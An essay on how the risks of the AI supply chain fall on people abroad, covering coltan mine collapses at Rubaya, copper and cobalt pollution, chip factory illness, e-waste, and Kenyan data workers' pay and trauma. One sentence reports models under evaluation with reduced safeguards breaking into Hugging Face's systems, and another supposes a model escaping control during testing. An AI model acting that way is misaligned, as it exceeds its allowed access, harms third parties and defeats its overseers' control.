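# Who Bears the Risks of the AI Supply Chain

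## What is exported risk, and what would make it unjust?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends on a lot of physical and human work that users never see. The AI supply chain consists of mining metals, making chips, building data centers, labeling data, testing unfinished models and eventually throwing the equipment away. Each step has its dangers, and the people who face them often live in a different country from those who plan the work and profit from it. An exported risk is a chance of harm created by decisions in one country and borne mainly by people in another.

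### One chain, from ore to model

In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) chose the supply chain behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as their case because it is unusually well documented.

The AI supply chain starts with metals. *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (Valdivia, 2024) reports that NVIDIA, the American company that designs the chips OpenAI uses, obtains gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten from 259 companies on six continents. Tantalum comes from coltan, an ore mined at Rubaya in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, among other places. On 28 January 2026 a mining area there collapsed, burying traders, women and children along with the diggers. Local civil society groups put the toll at 300 or more dead and about a hundred missing, according to Le Soft International's *Plus de 300 morts à Rubaya* (2026). The rebel movement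 M23 controls the site and reportedly raises up to $1 million a month by taxing its output. The newspaper does not trace the ore to any particular chip, so Rubaya illustrates the danger at this end of the chain but is not evidence about OpenAI's own hardware.

Far fewer companies make the decisions at the next step. NVIDIA holds an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market for top-end AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. These companies take much of the profit, while factory workers face the hazards of manufacture. The people of Taiwan face a less definite risk, because the world's reliance on the island's factories has sharpened tension between the United States and China.

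The chips then go into data centers. In Iowa, Microsoft built the supercomputer that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The two companies made the decisions, and local residents share their water and power grid with the machines. OpenAI also hired an outsourcing firm, Sama, which paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label harmful text. OpenAI got a less toxic chatbot and Sama got the contract, but the workers had to read the text. Testing carries risks too. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was evaluating with reduced safeguards had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A data center's chips last about five years on average, and much of the discarded equipment ends up in landfills or incinerators, often in poorer countries.

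### Risk, externality and exported risk

In ordinary speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), distinguishes this sense from several technical ones. Sometimes "risk" means the probability of the bad event. In many disciplines it now means the expected value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity, often the number of deaths. On that measure, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as the same risk as one certain death.

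Expected value helps compare hazards, but it doesn't account for who might die. It is the same whether the victim owns the plant, works in it or lives across a border from it. It also can't be calculated without a probability. Decision theorists use "uncertainty" rather than "risk" when probabilities are missing or only partly known, and some of the gravest AI risks fall into that category. Below, "risk" therefore loosely means a chance of harm, with numbers where they are available.

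An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Buyers tend to buy more when they do not pay for the damage. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

Exported risks and externalities overlap but are not the same. A factory that poisons the next town's river imposes an externality without exporting risk. A miner abroad who knows how dangerous a pit is, and earns a wage high enough to make up for it, bears an exported risk, but the price of the ore already includes that risk. An economist might find nothing to correct in this case. Whether the arrangement is just depends on whether the miner had any reasonable alternative, which the price does not show.

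How a risk came to fall where it did also matters. Valdivia quotes a definition of supply chains as the way firms place each part of production wherever best suits labor costs, access to raw materials or closeness to markets. People almost anywhere can label data, for example by flagging abusive text, and companies send this work to outsourcing centers in poorer countries because wages are lower and labor laws weaker. These companies chose to move the risk and could have kept it at home, so it is fair to ask whether the workers got the protection that workers at home would have had.

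Some risks are tied to the location of a resource, such as a coltan deposit. The choice is then whether to mine there and on what terms, and comparing the mine with a hypothetical one in California does not help much.

Other risks are not tied to any one place. If a model escaped control during testing and spread through the world's computer networks, or if AI caused a global catastrophe, people everywhere would be in danger, though no one had singled them out. A government can close a mine or turn away an outsourcing firm, but it has no comparable way to refuse a risk that starts in a laboratory abroad and reaches every country.

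### Environmental justice

American activists and scholars developed a language for complaints of this kind during disputes over toxic waste. The best-known dispute began in 1978, when illegal dumping left PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along 241 miles of North Carolina roads. According to *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills*, a 1983 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, state officials looked at more than 90 sites for burying the contaminated soil and narrowed them to two that they rated essentially equivalent. The site in Warren County was available, but the one in Chatham County was public land that the county would not sell and the state had no legal power to take.

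The landfill went to Warren County's Shocco Township, which was 66 percent Black in a state that was 22 percent Black. Mean family income in the township was $10,367, against $19,513 statewide. In 1982 the local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People asked a federal court to stop the project as racial discrimination. The court refused, saying that nobody in the earlier hearings and lawsuits had suggested race was a motive. Police arrested more than 500 protesters, and the state went ahead. Still, the U.S. Department of Energy, in its history of the movement, credits the protest with turning scattered local complaints into a national cause.

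The sociologist Robert Bullard had found a similar pattern in Houston in 1979, while collecting evidence for a lawsuit. All five city-owned landfills and six of the city's eight incinerators were in Black neighborhoods. Bullard recalls in Scientific American's *The Father of Environmental Justice Exposes the Geography of Inequity* that Black people made up 25 percent of the population, but 82 percent of the garbage went to their neighborhoods. The residents lost the lawsuit because they could not prove that anyone had intended to discriminate.

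How far race explains such patterns is disputed. GAO found that three of the four commercial or state landfills it examined in eight southeastern states were in mostly Black areas, but four is a small sample, and the agency did not try to determine why the sites were chosen. A 1987 national study by the United Church of Christ concluded that race was the most significant factor. Critics answered that cheap land explains the choice of sites better, or that poor and minority families moved in afterwards because housing near a dump costs less. The critics may be right about some sites. Even so, Chatham County could block the landfill by declining to sell, while Warren County's opponents went to court three times and lost, and that difference in power is troubling whatever the officials intended.

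Schlosberg (2004), in *Reconceiving Environmental Justice*, studied what activist groups were demanding and concluded that environmental justice has three strands:

- Distribution is about who gets the environmental harms and who gets the benefits.
- Participation is about whether affected people have a real part in the decisions.
- Recognition is about whether institutions and the wider society respect those people, their knowledge and their ways of living.

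The OECD's *A primer on environmental justice* says that environmental justice has no universal definition but describes it in much the same terms. Warren County's landfill was a failure of participation as well as distribution. The state held its public hearing in January 1979 to inform residents of a site it had already selected, and the federal law on PCBs did not require even a hearing. As for recognition, Bullard remembers the judge in the Houston case using a demeaning racial term for the Black plaintiffs.

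Some theorists of justice think recognition is a needless addition, because fair distribution already requires treating everyone as an equal. Schlosberg replies that assuming respect in a theory does not produce it in practice. Officials who look down on a community do not invite it to the meeting about where to put a dump, and communities left out of the meeting tend to get the dump. The strands therefore need separate attention. Doubling a Kenyan data worker's pay would improve distribution, but the worker would still have no say over how many hours of violent text to read in a day or what help is available afterwards.

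Risks are harder to contest when they cross a national border. Warren County's residents could use their own courts, and Walter Fauntroy, a delegate in the US Congress whom police arrested at the protest, later requested the GAO investigation. Data workers in Nairobi have no such representative in Washington, though decisions made in the United States shape their working day.

### Applying the idea to AI

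In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, the French sociologist Paola Tubaro (2025) tries to map AI's burdens country by country. She borrows the term "footprint" from ecology, where it originally measured the resources a population consumes. Her "dual footprint" covers AI's total impact on the natural and social surroundings that supply it, so it includes both lithium mines and data-labeling offices.

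Tubaro traces how Argentina supplies the United States with lithium and data work, while Madagascar sends nickel and cobalt to Japan and South Korea, and data work to France, its former colonial ruler. Argentine data workers usually have another job, and because the platforms offer no protection, the employer in that job in effect provides it. Madagascan data workers often live with their parents because the pay does not cover the cost of living in the capital. In both countries, part of the cost of AI falls on families or firms that have no contract with anyone in the industry, which makes it an externality in the strict sense.

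The benefits are real but uneven. Argentines earn dollars during an economic crisis. Mining accounted for 32.2 percent of Madagascar's exports in 2021, but only about 1 percent of government revenue. Tubaro relies on published sources and covers two sets of countries, and official statistics do not separate AI from the rest of the electronics trade. She can therefore show where the burdens fall, but not how much of Argentina's lithium ends up in AI hardware.

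Valdivia looks instead at the relations between firms. She takes the phrase "supply chain capitalism" from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who used it for chains of subcontractors that are legally independent but must meet the demands of the whole chain. NVIDIA, which leaves every phase of manufacturing to suppliers, fits this description well. This legal independence is a large part of why responsibility is so hard to assign, because the company that sets the terms rarely employs the injured worker. Valdivia also did three months of fieldwork in Querétaro, Mexico, a region that is short of water and has a growing number of data centers.

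*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a review for the German computing society, likewise concludes that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalized communities while a few resource-rich actors benefit. It synthesizes existing literature and uses six interviews as illustration, so it adds little independent evidence to the case studies.

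The common description of risk as exported from the Global North, roughly the richer countries, to the Global South, roughly the poorer ones, is convenient but not very accurate. Muldoon and colleagues warn against treating the South as a single group of victims. Many Argentine data workers are university graduates from the better-off part of society, while the United States includes both Warren County and the Iowans who live near Microsoft's machines. Muldoon and colleagues add that if they had studied a Chinese developer, they would have found much of the data work going to inland regions of China. In that case, the risk would move to poorer people within the same country.

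### Four questions

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) first identifies who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, roles that one person can combine. It then looks for troubling combinations. A skier holds all three roles, which is why few people object to skiing. A family living below an unstable mine tailings dam may be exposed to the risk without benefiting from it or having a say in it.

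Adding what happens after an accident turns these roles into four questions, which apply to every link in the chain.

*Who gains?* A country's gain may not reach the district with the mine, so the answer has to name people and not only governments.

*Who is exposed?* Besides workers this includes bystanders, who neither work on, use nor have agreed to the activity that endangers them.

Whether exported risk is unjust depends partly on who agreed to it. A demanding standard is prior informed consent, which means agreement given before an activity starts, with knowledge of its risks and the power to refuse. Chatham County had the power to refuse.

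If someone is injured and has no workable claim against the company that caused the harm, they and their family usually bear the cost.

An exported risk is not necessarily unjust. People knowingly take dangerous jobs for foreign companies and sometimes do well out of them. The case against a risk is strongest when the people exposed gain little, could not refuse and cannot claim compensation from anyone. Most of the AI supply chain is less clear-cut because it meets some of these conditions but not others, and a good wage does not obviously make up for having no say in the risk.

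## Who bears the risks of mining and hardware manufacture?

The deadliest accidents in the AI supply chain happen in mines, but AI companies buy only a small part of what those mines produce. We therefore look at the harm first and then work out AI's share of it.

### What a server contains

Many companies trained their AI models in the early 2020s on NVIDIA's A100 processor. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) lists what an A100 contains, using measurements from one that Falk's team took apart and ground up. Copper accounts for 1,374 grams, about 91 percent of the total mass. Nearly all of the copper is in the heatsink, the metal block that carries heat away from the chip. The remaining mass is mostly iron (46 grams), tin (20), silicon (13) and nickel (11).

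The laboratory found no tantalum, gallium or rare earths (a group of metals used in strong magnets), although it chose one of its procedures partly to detect tantalum and gallium. The samples weighed only 1.2 grams each, so the tests could have missed small amounts. Schön and colleagues report that an ordinary server contains 0.3 grams of tantalum, used in capacitors (small components that steady the voltage), and up to 5 grams of rare earths, depending on its hard disks. The A100 contains only 0.017 grams of cobalt. Data centers also need backup batteries, and many lithium-ion batteries contain cobalt, so most of AI's cobalt is probably in the backup batteries.

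| Material | One A100 | Standard server | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,374 g | 1,000 g | Chile is the largest miner, China the largest refiner |
| Tin | 20 g | 60 g | Indonesia is the second-largest producer |
| Cobalt | 0.017 g | no figure | Congo mines about three quarters, China refines most of it |
| Tantalum | not listed | 0.3 g | Congo is a leading miner |
| Gallium | not listed | no figure | China does 95 percent of refining |
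| Rare earths | not listed | 0.7–5 g | Mostly China |

The cobalt share comes from Tubaro and the gallium share from Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. "Congo" here means the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Manufacturers do not publish full lists of materials for AI servers, but they clearly need more metal than ordinary servers. A typical AI server holds eight processors. If each contained as much copper as an A100, the processors alone would contain 11 kilograms of it.

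### Tantalum from Rubaya

Rubaya, which the M23 rebels have held since 2024, produces about 15 percent of the world's coltan. Local people dig there by hand for a few dollars a day, according to Reuters' *Over 200 killed in coltan mine collapse in eastern Congo* (2026).

Civil society groups counted at least 300 dead in the January 2026 collapse at the Rubaya coltan mine in eastern Congo. Associated Press' *Mine collapses in eastern Congo, leaving at least 200 dead* (2026) reported the rebel authorities' lower figure of at least 200. An adviser to the rebel-appointed governor then gave a confirmed count of at least 227, according to Nation Thailand's *Rubaya coltan mine collapse in eastern Congo kills more than 200* (2026). Only about 20 injured people were in treatment, presumably because few people survive being buried. The rebels run the site and had a reason to keep the number low, while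 the civil society groups wanted the site closed. A collapse at the same site in June 2025 had already claimed hundreds of victims, Le Soft International reports.

Congo's mines ministry said that another landslide at Rubaya, on 3 March 2026, had killed more than 200 people, including 70 children, and blamed the rebels for allowing mining without safety standards. A senior M23 official told the Associated Press that there had been no landslide, only bombing, and that about five people had died. The BBC could not establish which account was true, because aid agencies have little access to Rubaya and its phone connections often fail (Makumeno, *DR Congo government says 200 killed after landslide at rebel-held mine*).

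CFDD-RDC, a Congolese women's rights organization, recorded several dozen deaths among diggers between May and September 2026, along with abductions, forced disappearances and sexual violence, according to allAfrica's *L'ONG CFDD-RDC alerte sur des violations des droits humains* (2026).

The people on the hillside had almost nobody to protect them. The Congolese government banned mining there in 2025, but it had already lost control of the site, so the ban had no effect on safety. The rebels who control it profit from the mining. The market women who died in January were there to sell goods to the miners and earned nothing from the coltan itself.

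### Tracing the ore

Ore changes hands many times before its metal reaches a server. Diggers sell to local traders, who sell to exporters, who sell to smelters. A smelter buys from many mines and blends the ore to keep its grade steady. Once the ore has been turned into tantalum powder, a buyer cannot tell which mine the metal came from. Capacitor makers buy the powder, and board makers buy the capacitors. NVIDIA's 259 metal suppliers therefore depend on a much larger number of mines.

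Tracing schemes concentrate on the ore's journey to the smelter. In ITSCI, a scheme the tin industry set up, agents attach a numbered tag to each bag of ore near the mine and record the tag again when the ore is sold. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an association of companies that use these metals, arranges audits to check whether smelters can account for what they buy. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies listed in the United States to investigate and disclose whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold comes from Congo or its neighbors.

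A tag shows where somebody attached it, which may not be where the ore came from. If a trader fills a tagged bag with ore from another hill, the paperwork still looks right. Ore smuggled across a border can also end up with paperwork that hides its origin. UN experts say there is evidence that Congolese minerals leave through Rwanda, which they also accuse of backing M23. Rwanda rejects the accusations. Argus Media (2026) reported that tantalum ore prices in Rwanda jumped when the January collapse stopped the flow from Rubaya. The jump is consistent with Rwandan traders handling Rubaya's ore, although losing 15 percent of the world's coltan would probably have raised prices elsewhere too.

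Whether a mine is free of conflict can also change over time. allAfrica's *Many Killed in Coltan Mine Disaster in East* (2026) includes a 2014 photograph of the Luwowo mine near Rubaya, a mine believed at the time to be free of conflict. Ten years later, M23 controlled Rubaya.

*Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a discussion among specialists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. One scholar with long experience of Congo's mines said that many early transparency schemes had failed because nobody enforced them, and that companies had often ignored abuses to keep their access to the minerals. Participants thought there were already plenty of laws and standards, but no way to make companies and governments follow them. One example of leverage was the International Monetary Fund's threat to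 suspend a $300 million loan after Congo failed to disclose a contract.

Tracing schemes can be useful even if they let some conflict ore through. Some at the workshop said that certification can give producers access to markets and bring some disclosure, and that campaigns aimed at consumer brands have changed how some companies behave. Buyers who can't tell a legal mine from a rebel one may avoid the whole region, and legal diggers would then lose their income. That seems a good reason to keep the schemes and improve them, but a smelter's certificate is still not strong evidence that a particular server contains no tantalum from Rubaya.

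### Copper, cobalt and lithium

Copper makes up most of a processor's weight, but Section 1502 does not cover it. The worst effects of copper mining come from pollution, and copper sales do not fund a war as sales of Rubaya's coltan do. In southern Congo the same mines often produce copper and cobalt, so a server's copper can come from places better known for cobalt.

In *Critical Minerals, Water Insecurity and Injustice*, Nunbogu, Farsi and colleagues (2026) of the United Nations University's water institute (UNU-INWEH) collected evidence on people living near such mines. In Congo, 72 percent of respondents reported skin diseases and 56 percent of women and girls reported gynecological problems. About 30 percent of mining sites employ children. The institute's summary, *Rush for Critical Minerals Echoes Oil Extraction Injustice* (2026), reports that maternity wards near the mines also recorded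 more birth defects than wards farther away. Neural tube defects, which damage a baby's brain or spine, occurred in 10.9 of every 10,000 births.

The summary has no matching rate for the distant wards, so the size of the difference is unclear. The first two percentages come from residents' own reports, and 64 percent of Congo's population lacked basic drinking water in 2024, which causes illness whether or not there is a mine nearby. Researchers also found higher cobalt concentrations in umbilical cord blood than in the mothers' blood. This is good evidence that cobalt reaches babies before birth, but not that it caused the defects.

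Nunbogu and Madani (2026) write in *The AI boom is built on the backs of the world's poorest* that some rivers near copper and cobalt mines have become too acidic to drink from and that fish stocks have collapsed. They also point to Antofagasta, a mining region in northern Chile, where lung cancer rates are nearly three times the national average. Mining may not be the main reason, because Antofagasta's drinking water contained very high levels of natural arsenic from 1958 to 1970, and epidemiologists have linked that exposure to lung cancer decades later.

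Large copper mines have fatal accidents too. In July 2025 a tunnel collapse killed six workers at El Teniente, which the Chilean state owns. Mining accidents also happen in rich countries. In 2014 the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in Canada released about 25 million cubic meters of toxic waste into rivers and lakes. Unlike the families at Rubaya, people who live near such mines can at least name the company.

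Tubaro's case studies add two battery metals. Argentina is the second-largest exporter of lithium to the United States and holds about a fifth of the world's resources. Investors have been reluctant to build processing plants during its economic crises, so the country mostly sells raw lithium and is exposed to price swings. Tubaro cites a count of 28 social conflicts around Argentine mines in 2022, typically over revenue or environmental damage. In Chile's Salar de Atacama, lithium mining accounts for up to 65 percent of the region's water use. The water table near the brine wells fell by as much as nine meters between 1990 and 2015, according to UNU-INWEH.

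A Japanese company and a South Korean one jointly own Madagascar's Ambatovy nickel and cobalt mine, the country's largest-ever foreign investment. In 2023, Japan, South Korea and other East Asian countries bought about two thirds of Madagascar's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports. Tubaro reports evidence of harm to communities around the mine. Almost half of Madagascar's people don't know how much mineral wealth the country has, which makes it hard for people to press for better terms.

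### Factories and scrap

In chip and electronics factories, the main danger is long exposure to chemicals. Chipmaking uses about 500 chemicals, according to Schön and colleagues. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that making circuit boards exposes workers to lead, nickel and brominated flame retardants. Some of the pollution also leaves the plant. TSMC discharged an estimated 71 billion liters of wastewater in 2022, with contaminants such as hydrofluoric acid, though this figure covers all of its chips, including those for phones and cars.

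Workers in South Korea have fought for years over what this exposure did to them. Hwang Yu-mi, who worked at a Samsung chip plant in Giheung, died of leukemia in 2007 at the age of 22. Her father campaigned with other families for more than a decade, and in 2018 Samsung apologized and agreed to compensate workers who had fallen ill. The campaign was difficult partly because it is rarely possible to prove what caused one person's leukemia, which can take years to appear and also affects people who have never been inside a factory.

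The best-known case in Taiwan is closer to an exported risk, because the company was American. RCA ran an electronics plant in Taoyuan whose solvents polluted the groundwater. Former workers with cancer and other illnesses sued, and Taiwanese courts ordered compensation. Both disputes concern factories that predate modern AI, and RCA's plant mostly made parts for televisions. They are a reason to look for similar illness among people who make AI chips, but they do not show that it exists.

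Disposal is the last stage, and the evidence about it conflicts. Participants in the Princeton workshop said that operators replace AI processors every two or three years and incinerate the old chips, because recovering the metal costs more than the metal is worth. This is plausible for the chip itself, since an entire A100 processor contains only 0.04 grams of gold, but a scrap dealer can easily sell the 1.3 kilograms of copper in the heatsink.

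The companies' own figures are more favorable. Microsoft reused or recycled almost 91 percent of its retired servers and other data center hardware in 2024, Trellis (2025) reports. At Google, 8.8 million components went to reuse or resale that year, according to its *Ten years of data center circularity*. These figures don't track hardware after it is sold, so neither company has to count a resold server that a second owner abroad throws away.

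Tubaro notes that more than three quarters of the world's electronic waste goes undocumented, so nobody knows how much AI hardware ends up abroad. People who dismantle discarded hardware are exposed to lead, cadmium and mercury. Since 2025 the Basel Convention, a treaty on cross-border waste, has required the importing country's consent for shipments of any electronic waste, but the United States has never ratified the treaty. The amount of waste is likely to grow. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Reichman University project millions of tonnes from generative AI servers by 2030, according to *Garbage Out*.

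### How much of the harm is AI's?

The simplest method is to multiply the harm at a mine by AI's share of demand for the mineral. For tantalum, nobody publishes that share, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

Congo's government estimates that Rubaya produces 112 to 125 tonnes of coltan a month, or roughly 1,400 tonnes a year. If that is 15 percent of the world's supply, the total is about 9,300 tonnes. If a quarter of this is tantalum, the world's supply of the metal is about 2,300 tonnes. If manufacturers built two million AI servers a year, each with 3 grams of tantalum, ten times the amount in a standard server, they would need 6 tonnes, or about a quarter of one percent of the tantalum supply.

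The rebels' count for January and the ministry's disputed count for March total about 400 deaths. On these assumptions, AI's share would be one death, or a tenth of a death using the standard server's 0.3 grams.

The data are better for copper. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centers to need 512,000 tonnes of it in 2030, about 2 percent of world demand in 2024. Falk and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will make up nearly 70 percent of data center demand by then. Multiplying the two puts AI's copper use in 2030 at about 1.4 percent of 2024 world demand. If pollution from a copper mine made 1,000 people ill, AI's share would be 14 people.

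This average share treats every tonne of copper alike, so it does not show how much mining would stop if AI companies bought no copper. The IEA's *Outlook for key minerals* projects that copper demand will grow by 30 percent by 2040. If it grows evenly, demand will be about 11 percent higher in 2030 than in 2024, and AI's 1.4 percent would be about an eighth of that increase. If a new mine opens to meet rising demand and makes 1,000 people ill, AI's share would be about 125 people, nine times as many as under the average share. For an old mine that would have kept running anyway, AI's share would be close to zero.

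The one-eighth figure is probably too high. It counts all of AI's copper in 2030 as new demand, although data centers were already using some in 2024. Mines also don't have to dig an extra tonne for every tonne AI companies buy, because higher prices lead other buyers to use less and recyclers to supply more.

Data center demand for gallium in 2030 may equal 11 percent of the world's 2024 total, a far larger share than for copper. But most gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina for aluminum, so when demand rises, refineries can recover more gallium from material they already process. AI could therefore take a large share of the gallium and add very little to the damage that bauxite mining does.

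The marginal effect of AI demand at Rubaya could be larger than the average share suggests, because a person with a shovel can start digging soon after the price rises, while an industrial mine takes years to build. Nobody appears to have measured how much diggers there respond to demand from AI.

Most of the harm at mines has causes other than AI, under either method. Global demand rose 70 percent for cobalt and 40 percent for nickel between 2017 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. The IEA expects lithium demand to grow fivefold by 2040, mainly because of electric vehicles and energy storage. Tubaro cites a life cycle study, which found that running one generative AI service for a year takes as much mineral and metal as making 5,659 smartphones, almost all of it for users' own devices and web servers.

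Some alarming figures are small relative to the industry. Falk and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 used up about 5,000 A100 GPUs and involved extracting and disposing of 7 tonnes of toxic material. Nearly all of that is copper, which they count as toxic because its dust and fumes endanger people who mine and process it. The world uses more than 25 million tonnes of copper a year, so GPT-4's share was less than one part in three million.

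AI's share will rise as companies buy more hardware, though it is hard to say whether each new processor needs more metal than the last. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) estimated the impact of making 174 NVIDIA cards released between 2013 and 2024. Carbon emissions per card rose, but metal depletion stayed roughly constant. This second result largely follows from their model, which assigns every card the same metal depletion for the board, casing and heatsink, based on the A100. That fixed amount is far larger than anything the chip adds, and it would not change if a newer card had a heavier heatsink.

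A company cannot judge how careful it has to be from its small share of the deaths. Phone makers, aircraft manufacturers and makers of gas turbines also buy tantalum, and most of them could calculate a small share too, but the shares still add up to everyone who died at Rubaya. Each of these companies can ask its suppliers which smelters they use and stop buying from those that cannot account for their ore, and asking takes the same effort whatever the company's share of the deaths.

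## Who bears the risks of data labeling?

Data work is the labeling, rating, writing or moderating of material that developers use to train and check AI. It is easier to trace to AI than Rubaya's ore because the developer orders the work for a particular purpose and sets the instructions. When the work harms someone, the harm is therefore usually attributable entirely to AI.

Data workers risk losing their income without warning and doing unpaid work. Those who screen violent or sexual material also risk psychological injury.

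### What data workers do

A labeler might draw a box around each pedestrian in a photograph or mark a comment as hate speech, and a model learns from thousands of such examples. Raters compare outputs. Kirn Gill II, who works on Google projects for the Canadian vendor Telus, ranks the results of two versions of a search algorithm shown side by side. He was one of the workers who spoke to AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a Californian advocacy group, for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Chatbot developers collect similar judgments on pairs of answers and train the model toward the kind that raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers also write sample answers for a model to imitate and try to provoke unfinished models into giving false or toxic answers.

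Social media moderators decide whether to remove posts, and their decisions also become training data for automatic filters. Other workers label the same kind of material only to train models to recognize it, as Sama's Kenyan staff did for OpenAI. Most research on psychological harm concerns social media moderators, so AI developers are responsible for only part of the harm it describes.

### How the chain passes on risk

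AI developers rarely hire data workers themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries, as the Dutch research organization SOMO found in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026). Some, like Sama, are outsourcing firms with employees and offices. Others, like Scale AI's Outlier, are platforms that hand out tasks online to people they treat as self-employed. Intermediaries may also subcontract. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, gets some of them from at least seven other firms. These raters often get less paid leave than GlobalLogic's own staff.

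A single client can account for 14 to 48 percent of a data labeling vendor's revenue, while the big client companies spread their work over several vendors and can drop any of them. In 2023, American raters at Appen who helped train Google's AI won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The next year Google ended the contract, which had brought in about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Appen cut costs by $13.5 million and let go at least 100 employees. Nobody has published how many of its self-employed workers lost their projects.

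Google said it had ended the contract to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. Other vendors could easily conclude that Appen lost the contract because of the raise, though the timing does not prove it. A vendor that draws this conclusion will hold wages down without the client having to ask.

Workers can also lose work when large companies compete. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI, and Google, reportedly worried that Meta would learn about its plans, took its business elsewhere. A month later Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence links the investment to workers' earnings or opportunities.

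Platform workers often go unpaid for part of their work when a task runs long or fails. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that reviewing a YouTube video might take ten minutes when the system allowed, and paid for, only five. A former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if the attempt failed. A failed attempt still gave the developer useful evidence, for free, that the model could withstand two hours of attack.

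Injury is easy to overlook in this arrangement because nobody in the chain has to check for it. Amazon vets the labeling vendors on its cloud marketplace for security and for whether their staff sign confidentiality agreements, but SOMO found no sign that it checks working conditions. Microsoft's own assessment of its AI supply chain listed low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions among the risks to data workers. Google has adopted guidelines for buying data work ethically. SOMO argues that outsiders can hardly judge whether such steps help, because the companies reveal so little about their vendors.

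### Pay and contracts in Kenya

Former content moderators have used the European Union's data protection law to see the terms of their own employment. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five moderators who had worked for Sama or for Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, requested their files. Both companies have European operations, but both at first replied that Kenyan law applied. After months of emails, four of the five received a contract or a letter of appointment.

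Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "customer service representative" after saying the job was to translate text. Sama's main contracts did not describe the tasks. One came with a separate job description, written in the language of customer service, that did not mention traumatic material. That omission bears on whether signing it counts as consent. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months. Sama's confidentiality agreement lasted for five years after the job ended and was broad enough to cover working hours and tasks.

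The five people who requested the documents are a very small sample, and all are public critics of the industry. Who they are matters less than usual, though, because the documents come from the companies.

Sama paid 40,000 Kenyan shillings a month plus an allowance of 20,000, and Teleperformance paid 30,000 to 36,000. At a 45-hour week and 130 shillings to the dollar, that is about $2.40 an hour at Sama and $1.20 to $1.40 at Teleperformance. These figures exclude bonuses, which depended on targets that the workers' contracts did not specify.

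*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, surveyed 81 data workers, nearly all of them moderators in Kenya and most of them formerly at Sama. Of the 58 who answered about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a national average of $590. Fifteen of 63 respondents had contracts shorter than three months, and another seven had no contract. Twenty-seven of 61 had agreed to work more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 actually did.

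The African Content Moderators Union, which has backed lawsuits against Meta, distributed the survey through its own network, and 67 of the respondents no longer had the job. People who have lost their jobs and stayed in touch with a union probably have more grievances than current workers, so the survey likely overstates how common some complaints are, such as the fear of reprisal that 52 of 63 reported. The pay figures are more trustworthy because the most common answer, $251 to $500 a month, is consistent with Sama's contracts, which work out at about $460.

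Outside scrutiny has had some effect. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers out of ten, initially gave Sama a zero. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored five in 2023, but its score fell to three in the next assessment.

Fairwork rated 16 online gig platforms in 2025, and only four could show that workers earned at least the local minimum wage after costs, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing*. The other 12 may still have paid the minimum, since a platform that keeps no record of unpaid hours cannot show whether it did.

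### Psychological harm

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides the best clinical evidence on moderators. In the first study, 166 people who moderated for international contractors filled in standard questionnaires online. The researchers targeted workers in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Respondents spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and two thirds handled images or other records of child abuse. About 26 percent scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5 percent scored above the cutoff for depression. Estimates of yearly prevalence in the general population range from 0.2 to 8.4 percent for PTSD and 2.2 to 10.4 percent for depression.

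A questionnaire can't diagnose PTSD, however. In the second study, trained interviewers assessed 19 moderators around Seattle, along with 26 data labelers and technical support staff whose jobs did not involve disturbing content. Five of the 19 moderators had probable PTSD according to a questionnaire, but only one did according to the interviews. That is about 5 percent, but with so few moderators, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 26 percent.

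The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators and in none of the 26 labelers and support staff in the comparison group. Eleven moderators had suffered major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven people in the comparison group. Three months later the two groups no longer differed on depression. However, 31 percent of the comparison group also scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for depression, so some of the strain may come from something other than the images, such as the pandemic, which overlapped with the study.

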